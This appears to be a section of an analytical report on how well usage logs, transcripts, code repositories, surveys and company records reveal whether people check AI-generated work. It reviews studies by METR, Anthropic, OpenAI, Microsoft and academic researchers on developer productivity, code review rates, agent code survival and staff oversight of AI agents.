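OpenAI has tried to infer the quality of answers from how users react. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label each interaction good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Interactions labelled good were about three times as common as those labelled bad in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025.

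This has one clear advantage over Anthropic's success measure because the evidence comes from the user instead of from a model's opinion of a related model's work. But users usually reply before they have done much with the answer. If the analyst writes "Great, now make it shorter", the model will probably label the interaction good. The label won't change if she finds the wrong growth figure in the association's report half an hour later. The final version of her summary can't be judged this way, because no message from her follows it.

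The high ratio is also surprising because earlier research on feedback in chat records found that users often complain and rarely praise. OpenAI's model may count milder signs of satisfaction, or ChatGPT's ordinary users may behave differently from the people whose chats are in public collections. Either way, the ratio depends heavily on how the model separates satisfied replies from uninformative ones.

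A rising ratio probably means that fewer people are expressing annoyance. Better answers are the obvious explanation, but the ratio doesn't show whether more of the answers were right.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran an experiment in early 2025 that shows how far an impression of speed can be from the truth (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether developers could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

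The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The researchers also labelled some of their screen recordings by hand to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9% of their time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions.

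That 9% is a rare direct measurement of checking. On the 119-minute task, it comes to about 11 minutes, a little over half of the extra 19, so checking doesn't account for the whole slowdown. Most of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. A chat log would contain their prompts and the model's suggestions, but little sign of that reading.

The result is a reason to doubt that asking users how much time they saved can fill the gaps in transcripts. These developers were experts on familiar projects, and they were still wrong about whether AI had saved them time. METR didn't test whether Claude would have made the same mistake when reading their transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than its own estimates, with trial results ranging from 56% down to negative values. It suggests that the trials may have captured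 work outside the chat or used older models.

The models tested are now old, which is a good reason not to apply the 19% to developers today. The trial was also small and covered large, mature projects whose developers already knew the code extremely well. AI may well help more when someone is new to a project or starting one from scratch.

### METR's follow-up and the tasks developers kept back

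METR ran another trial with newer tools and published the early results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on task time.

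METR doesn't trust these figures much, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the experiment understated AI's benefits. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are weak evidence of how much.

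Selection can bias both kinds of evidence, in opposite directions. Claude's users may bring it the tasks they expect to go well, which would make the success rate in the logs look too high. METR's developers held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, which made the measured benefit look too small. Screen recordings and careful timing don't solve this if people choose which work to submit.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

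A larger trial tested whether active use of AI led to better work in a laboratory, where success depends on physical results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

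The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

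Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for a model to analyse. Anyone reading their transcripts would have seen many engaged users receiving step-by-step instructions.

This impression could mislead in the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents and the models often suggested the wrong ones. People in the LLM group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people in the internet group, but the laboratory's records showed that they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. From the chat alone, the faster start could easily have looked like a time saving.

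Hong and colleagues also tested whether heavier use went with success on the cell task, the only one with enough successes for the analysis. Neither the amount of text a participant exchanged with the models nor the number of images uploaded predicted who succeeded. For the amount of text, the best estimate was that heavier use went with 39% higher odds of success, but the data were compatible with anything from 29% lower odds to nearly three times the odds. These results are a reason not to treat message counts as a substitute for results on the task, but they do not show that heavy use is useless.

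Unlike METR's developers, the LLM group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models had helped them. The internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

### What the biology trial leaves open

The trial could have missed an effect of the models. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

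The other results mostly favour the LLM group. On the cell task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

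So the models may have helped people get further without helping many more of them finish. A judge reading transcripts could reasonably count a conversation as a success if a novice gets past an obstacle, even if the experiment fails three weeks later for a different reason. Adding up successful conversations would then overstate how many people completed the work.

The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, so a similar trial with current models could turn out differently. Biology is also a hard test of a chatbot because lab work depends so much on manual skill. A market summary consists entirely of text, so a transcript should be a better guide to whether the summary is good than to whether cells were grown successfully.

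Hong and colleagues recorded participants' chats throughout the trial, as well as independent assessments of their samples. If a model scored those chats with Anthropic's question about task success, comparing its scores with the laboratory results would show how often it rated failed work as successful.

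## Coding agents and code repositories

In the biology trial, staff had to assess every sample before anyone could compare a participant's chats with the outcome. Software developers already record what happens to code as part of their normal work. Researchers can use these records to find out whether a developer kept the code an AI model wrote, whether a colleague commented on it and whether somebody later removed it. They can therefore follow AI output further in programming than in any other field, though even here no record shows a person reading the code.

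### Two records of the same change

A coding agent works through tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The provider's log can include all of these, the agent's requests for permission and the moments when the user interrupted it. The code sits in a repository, which stores every saved version. A saved set of changes is called a commit. On a team, a developer usually puts commits into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the shared code. Colleagues or automated tools review the proposal, and somebody merges it if it passes. A later change that undoes the merged changes is called a revert.

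Suppose a developer at the consulting firm asks an agent for a tool that converts the currencies in market summaries. The agent edits four files, writes some tests, runs them and opens a pull request. An AI reviewer leaves two comments, the agent deals with both, and a colleague clicks "approve" between meetings. These steps leave a very complete record of the change, but it's possible that no person has read any of the code.

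| Trace | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved permission request | A user, or a setting the user chose, let the action go ahead | Whether anyone read the command |
| Interruption | A person stopped the agent at that moment | Whether a mistake was the reason |
| Test run by the agent | A machine check passed or failed | Whether the test was the right one, and whether a person looked at the result |
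| Commit | A person or an agent saved the change | Whether anyone inspected it first |
| Approved review | An account other than the author's accepted the change | Whether a person controls that account, and how closely they read |
| Merge | The change met the project's rules | Whether those rules require a human reviewer |
| Revert | Somebody had a reason to undo the change | How many other faults nobody has noticed |

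The agent may have written the tests as well as the code, so the tests deserve particular care. If it misunderstood which exchange rate the firm uses, the code and the test could share the mistake, and the test would pass.

### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve and let it run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Interruptions went up as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the point where the agent stops.)

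Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That's a reasonable reading, and auto-approval isn't the same as neglect. Someone who lets the agent finish and then reads the whole change has checked more than someone who approves forty steps without reading them.

But the interruptions are fairly weak evidence that people are watching. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while users who turn on auto-approve have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if users paid less attention. Many also have little to do with mistakes. When Claude classified 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). If the 32%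 holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about three turns out of a hundred. In another 7% of interruptions, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code by hand. The log shows that these users left to do something, which may have been a check, but not what they found.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene "much more often". The rise is nearly a doubling, or four percentage points, so both descriptions are fair. The figures also have a selection problem, since people who complete 750 sessions within months of signing up may have been more trusting from the start.

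Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each tool call made through its API. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Staff who checked these labels found that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the company treats the figures as upper bounds. But the bounds cover only involvement that appears in the request. Anthropic notes that a customer's staff may review the work later, where it can't observe them.

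### What Anthropic's engineers said and what their logs recorded

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) combines usage logs with first-hand accounts from the same group of users. It draws on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Claude rated the later tasks as harder.

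Anthropic concludes from the logs that Claude needs less oversight, but the engineers' accounts are less clear-cut. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and they described checking Claude's output, especially when the stakes were high. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it. Reading code in an editor adds no turns to a transcript, so the engineers could have spent more time reviewing even as the human input visible in the logs fell by a third.

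The accounts may be unreliable because the survey wasn't anonymous, the respondents work for the company that sells the product, and they may have understood "fully delegate" in different ways. They also tended to give Claude work that was easy to verify, so a quick check may often have been enough. Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% after its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, but a count of merges doesn't measure how much of that code anyone read.

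### One prompt instead of thirteen

Usage logs can show scrutiny only in the messages people write, and people write fewer messages when they work with agents. In Anthropic's spring data, blog posts that took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork involved similar tasks to those that took one prompt in Claude Code. Across all types of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of AI autonomy, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same task. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so the product seems to matter as well as the model.

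Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, puts the typical session at about four turns, with around ten actions by Claude after each prompt. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that users question an answer in 10% of the messages they write after receiving one:

| Session | Messages that follow an answer | Chance of at least one question |
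|---|---|---|
| Blog post in chat or Cowork, 13 rounds | 12 | 72% |
| Typical Claude Code session, four turns | 3 | 27% |
| Blog post in Claude Code, one prompt | 0 | 0% |

If writers moved from chat to Claude Code and kept the same habits, the share of blog-post sessions with visible scrutiny would fall from 72% to zero.

Some users ask for checks in the first prompt instead of later. They might tell the agent to run the tests or give a source for every figure, but then the agent does the checking. Agents also run code and receive the errors directly, so users no longer need to paste in error messages, which are one of the better signs of human testing. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Better models could explain the drop, as could agents fixing their own mistakes before users see them.

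In the same report, Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if the model reading the transcript judges it successful and there is at least one hard signal, such as a matching commit, a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions met this standard 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice, compared with 28% to 33% at intermediate level or above. This measure is better than the success scores for chats, because a passing test is evidence about the code itself. But only the confirmation has to come from a person, who can give it after a glance. Managers had slightly higher rates than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't measure whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

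### How much agent code survives

Before agents, the usual measure of what developers did with AI code was the acceptance rate. Code-completion tools suggested a line or a few lines, the developer pressed a key to accept them, and the vendor calculated the share accepted. Each acceptance was at least a person's decision about a small piece of code. When an agent edits twenty files on its own, the developer makes no equivalent decision about each edit, so the acceptance rate is now mainly of historical interest.

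*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead traces code from agent sessions into the repository. Its data come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to commits, and who made the records public. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

The researchers measure survival by replaying every edit an agent made, in order, and tagging each line as the agent's or as older code. They then compare the result with the version the developer committed. Of all the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Agents overwrote some of the rest themselves, but the largest loss, nearly 30% of the lines, was code the developer chose not to commit.

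A discarded line is better evidence of human judgment than an approved permission request, because somebody decided against it. But that person may not have read it, since a developer can throw away a whole file after seeing the program crash. A surviving line is even harder to interpret. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. The researchers say the higher figure may reflect output that was closer to what the user wanted, or "lower user scrutiny". Survival alone can't show which explanation is right.

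The trend is also hard to interpret because the sample changed. The survival figure was 44.3% in the April release, but between April and September the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The figure also leaves out the worst failures, sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, because they don't reach the public record. The developers are early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it.

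Within those limits, the developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts in Claude Code sessions, and the rate was similar for vibe coding. A model classified the prompts. The developers also seem to have read the agents' plans, because finishing a plan accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. So people often object when they write further prompts to an agent, and the loss of visible scrutiny comes from sessions in which they write only one prompt.

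### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI tools.

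Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The company was also growing, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. Something had to give, and mostly it was human review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
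| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after. A reviewer may approve silently because the code is fine, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read it. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many silently. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The extra approvals probably didn't all get the same attention.

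Although the shares fell, the amount of checking rose. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 after. If the shares apply to those totals, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment from 39 to about 65. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. A provider would not have seen either increase even with complete transcripts from every developer, because the reviews took place on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.

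Late in the period, merging came to depend less on people as the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, but He and colleagues point out that it is weak evidence of quality once the standard for merging has changed.

AI-labelled pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. The decline in human review affected all the company's code, whether a person or AI wrote it, so it shows up only over time. Taken alone, the same-month comparison would suggest that AI had no effect on whether people reviewed code.

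### Review rates in other repositories

This was one company with a generous budget for AI tools and a public target, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author consistently gave formal reviews to about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI.

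That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people cause it. Among the group the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of these people were evidently already merging unreviewed code.

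Studies of open-source projects seem to disagree about whether reviewers check AI-written code less carefully. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. But pull requests from four of the five agents studied also attracted more comments than people's, which the paper presents as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. The faster merging may simply be because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks.

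The number of comments is a poor guide to whether people checked the code unless researchers know who wrote them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots produced about half of all comments. Merge speed is ambiguous too, because a reviewer can read and approve ten clear lines in a minute.

### Why a flat revert rate settles little

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly at this company, whereas we might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting bad code through. He and colleagues also looked at whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so these developers were doing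 more work in general rather than repairs in particular.

The most favourable explanation is that review still works. AI reviewers may catch problems that colleagues used to miss, and people may save their comments for the changes that need them. Or the code may have improved enough that less review does no harm. The results on bug fixes fit both explanations.

But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, so the revert rate partly measures checking. If 4% of pull requests had a serious fault and colleagues found half of those faults, the revert rate would be 2%. If faults rose to 6% and colleagues found only a third, the rate would still be 2%. Lax review could therefore lower the revert rate, even though a high rate is supposed to be a sign of lax review.

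Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the original change. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since AI tools write more regular titles and the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title. They also can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and fell only relative to other activity, which rose faster. The measure counts reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid, so it can't show whether the code people removed was written by AI.

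The other difficulty is the short follow-up. The bug-fix test looked only 7 and 14 days ahead. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025 and the data stop in April 2026, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months. Some faults take longer than that to cause trouble. Security weaknesses may cause no trouble until somebody exploits them, so they can be present without raising the revert rate. When Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner over their commits, vibe-coded ones introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. However, not every scanner warning is a real weakness, and people may vibe-code different kinds of software.

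He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports that. But it is no more consistent with sound review than with faults that nobody has found yet. Although a fall in review isn't itself a defect, the sharp fall in commented reviews makes undiscovered faults more worrying than they would have been two years earlier.

### From commits to releases

Later in the process, a developer releases the software for other people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted each generation of tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%, and the cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

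Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 180%, while projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. By these estimates, the number of commits per release more than doubled.

The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would increase their use of AI relative to human effort by only about 2.5%. The two are mostly complements, so making code cheaper to produce adds little unless people do the remaining work.

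Checking may well be part of that bottleneck, as the queues for human review at He and colleagues' company also suggest. But the gap reflects more than checking. Developers also have to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and support the people who use it. Agents may encourage smaller commits, or experiments that nobody meant to release. And some projects release software automatically after each merge, so their releases are no better evidence of human attention than their merges.

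Releasing software also doesn't mean that anyone relies on it. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

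## Surveys and company records joined to usage data

Few kinds of work outside programming leave a record like a code repository. To see what people in other kinds of work do after a chat ends, researchers have to join usage logs to another source, such as a survey, an employer's records or activity data from office software. None of the combined datasets below measured checking directly, although one puts an upper limit on how much people could have read.

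### Linking a survey to 9,700 people's sessions

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users as part of its Economic Index. It invited a random sample of users and linked their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. It randomly selected up to 20 sessions per person from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Anthropic describes the link as privacy-preserving, but the main text of its report doesn't explain what respondents agreed to.

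Linking survey responses to usage logs can correct mistakes that an analyst would make from the logs alone. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so an analyst who guessed people's jobs from their requests would have missed most of the managers. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other tasks.

Anthropic asked respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year. It also asked how likely people were to lose their jobs, and how they expected AI to affect their pay, job security, ability to find a new job, and the meaning, autonomy and human interaction in their work. Other questions covered the speed, scope and quality of their work. None of the results in the main text concerns whether people check Claude's output.

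The finding closest to the question of whether people check the output is about delegation. Anthropic calculated each person's automation share from their sampled sessions. People with higher shares were more optimistic about all six aspects of work, especially pay and finding a new job.

Enthusiasts may be more willing to hand tasks over. Anthropic tested this explanation by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude.ai, and the results hardly changed. But length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm, since someone who joined last month may be very enthusiastic. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule this explanation out. It also suggests that heavy delegators may already be getting more out of AI.

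Automation share doesn't measure how much people check the output, so it can't show whether people who check less feel better about their jobs. Feedback loops count as automation, so a programmer who runs every script and reports every error can have an automation share of 100%. A translator who hands over whole documents and then reads each line against the original can also have a share of 100%.

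The automation share is also a noisy measure of any one person's habits. If someone delegates in half of all their sessions, the share measured from a random 20 sessions would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and from a random five by about 22. Anthropic's figures for men and women imply that the standard deviation of the share across people is also about 22 points, so much of the apparent difference in delegation among the lightest users in the sample could be due to chance. This kind of noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so it doesn't cast doubt on the link between delegation and optimism. It would matter more if Anthropic used the same few sessions to identify individuals who rarely question Claude.

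The sample also has gaps. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic notes that people who completed the survey may differ from those who didn't. The five-session minimum could matter even more for a study of checking, because it excludes people who tried Claude a few times, found an invented source and stopped using it.

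### Why feeling productive is not evidence of checking

Most respondents reported gains in speed (86%), in the scope of their work (82%) and in its quality (69%). The quality figure isn't reliable evidence of checking, even indirectly, because respondents could say their work got better without having examined it.

An error that nobody finds can't lower anyone's opinion of the work. Suppose two analysts each get ten market summaries from Claude, three of which contain a wrong figure. One compares every figure with the trade association's report, which takes an afternoon, and finds all three mistakes. The other forwards all ten summaries unread. The second analyst will report a bigger gain in speed and may well report a bigger gain in quality. Careful checking could therefore make people's survey answers less favourable, and high satisfaction could reflect good output, good checking or no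 checking.

People can also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Extra output can add to the work of checking, or go unchecked. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff, employees estimated their productivity gain at 50%, which came from slightly less time on each type of task and considerably more output.

Perceived learning has similar problems. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. An analyst who reads that the German market grew by 14% will feel she has learned something whether or not the figure is right. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and don't rule out skill erosion. If people did lose skills, they could check the output as often as before but catch fewer errors.

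### Anthropic's records of its own staff

An employer can study more than survey answers because it also holds records of the work itself. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company they work for, which has more than 3,500 employees. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, they combined employment and AI usage records with staff surveys, calendars, internal communications, hiring decisions and 17 interviews. Most of these records exist whether or not an employee volunteers for a study. This reduces bias from who chooses to answer, but makes consent a more serious question than in a survey.

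By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every human hour. In Anthropic's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Diario TI explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and subagent, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. One employee with six agents running for 40 hours each would therefore produce a ratio of six to one, whatever the agents achieved.

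Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck, partly because about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports this correctly in the body of *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, but the summary published with it refers to 80% of session "delays", which is a different quantity.

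Some of the time that agents spend waiting could be time that people spend checking the output. Suppose an agent writes code for two minutes and a developer then reads it for eight before replying. The agent waits for 80% of the session, and the figure would be the same if the developer had taken an eight-minute break instead. Someone who looks after five agents in turn may also leave four of them waiting at once, and all four waits count. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that cut the waiting time by hurrying its reviewers might be worse off.

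### The reading load and the reading done

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. For non-technical staff, it would take about half the working week. Nobody measured how much of this output employees actually read. The estimate would be the same for a finance team that reads every word and one that reads nothing, if their agents wrote the same amount.

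The estimate starts from the number of tokens that agents produce. As Hochstein describes the method, the researchers assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

The first two columns of figures below come from Hochstein's account, apart from the percentage for engineering. The last column follows from them.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Most that one person could read in 40 hours |
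|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | All of it |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | All of it |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 9% |

Transcripts can't provide the limits in the last column because they leave the upper bound on checking at or near 100%. An engineer who spent a whole 40-hour week reading could get through only about a tenth of what their agents wrote. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of about 2,650 words a minute, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed reading speed.

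That is an upper bound on words read, and it is much weaker evidence of how many pieces of work somebody checked. The figures show that Anthropic's engineers don't read everything, but an engineer could skip nine words in ten and still check every task. They could run the program and read the final change without reading the thousands of lines the agent wrote on the way there. In the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues traced, about two-fifths of the agents' lines never reached a commit. The conversion from tokens to words is also rough for code, and people don't read code at the speed of prose.

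The limit has no effect on the legal and marketing teams. They would have time to read all the output if they gave up most or some of their other work, but the study's figures can't show whether they read it all.

### Meta-work, meetings and three times as many contracts

Another measure in the study, "meta-work", partly reflects checking. It covers building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for runs with several agents, having one agent sort other agents' requests, and having one agent review another's output. Only the last is clearly a check, and an AI model does it. A rise in meta-work could mean that people supervise agents more closely, or that they have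 found ways to read less of the output.

The other measure is time in meetings, which has risen 20% in a year for the median employee and 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Colleagues may well go over an agent's work in some of those meetings, but a calendar entry doesn't show that. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the study's description of private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". A provider's log misses checks made by asking a colleague, and this employer can miss them too, despite having far more data.

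Output per person rose steeply. Financial Express gives these figures for December 2025 to May 2026:

- code commits per engineer: 5.1 times the earlier level
- contracts processed per legal employee, and data queries per scientist: 3.1 times
- deals closed per salesperson: 1.7 times
- hires per recruiter, and invoices processed per accounts payable employee: 1.4 times

The contracts are the most interesting of these for a study of checking, because reading contracts closely is a large part of a company lawyer's job. If legal staff spent the same total time on contracts as before, the time per contract fell by about two-thirds, so a contract that used to get an hour would now get 19 minutes. The lawyers may have saved that time on drafting and spent as long reading as before, or the additional contracts may have been simple. Still, the estimated drop gives researchers a place to look for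 reduced checking, which a transcript of a lawyer's chat with Claude would not.

To test whether AI caused the increase in code, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started using agents. But the agents weren't assigned at random, and Diario TI reports that the researchers acknowledge the comparison is probably biased because engineers with more ambitious projects had more reason to adopt them.

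They also found no difference between human and agent code on several signs that code was later corrected or removed. This is somewhat reassuring, but like the flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied, it could also mean that reviewers are missing faults in both kinds of code.

Anthropic's staff may check output differently from people elsewhere, so these results may not apply to other companies. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, and people under that pressure may check less than they would in another job. But they also know the models' weaknesses better than most customers do, so they could be better at deciding what to check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the agents in question and, as Financial Express notes, is preparing to offer its shares to the public. The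 study does report some unflattering findings, including that staff can't keep up with their agents and that the company hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. But the conclusion that "human attention is the bottleneck" suits a company that also sells tools for automating supervision.

Outside researchers could reduce that problem. In Anthropic's pilot scheme, METR used the company's data to study how much newer models speed up work. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes how METR compared Claude's judgments of task length with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. METR has no product to sell, so this is a useful check on Anthropic's own validation. But neither can show how long people spent on the output afterwards.

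### Random access to an office assistant

Neither Anthropic study can separate the effects of AI from the traits of the people who use it heavily. Microsoft's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its email, meeting and document software, addressed this problem by giving workers access at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms over six months. It joins the random assignments to records of how the workers spent their time in Microsoft's applications. Random assignment makes the comparison between workers fair, but the firms chose to take part and may have been unusually keen on AI.

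In the second half of the trial, the roughly 80% of workers who used Copilot when they had access spent about two hours less on email each week. They also worked less outside normal hours. The researchers didn't detect a change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did.

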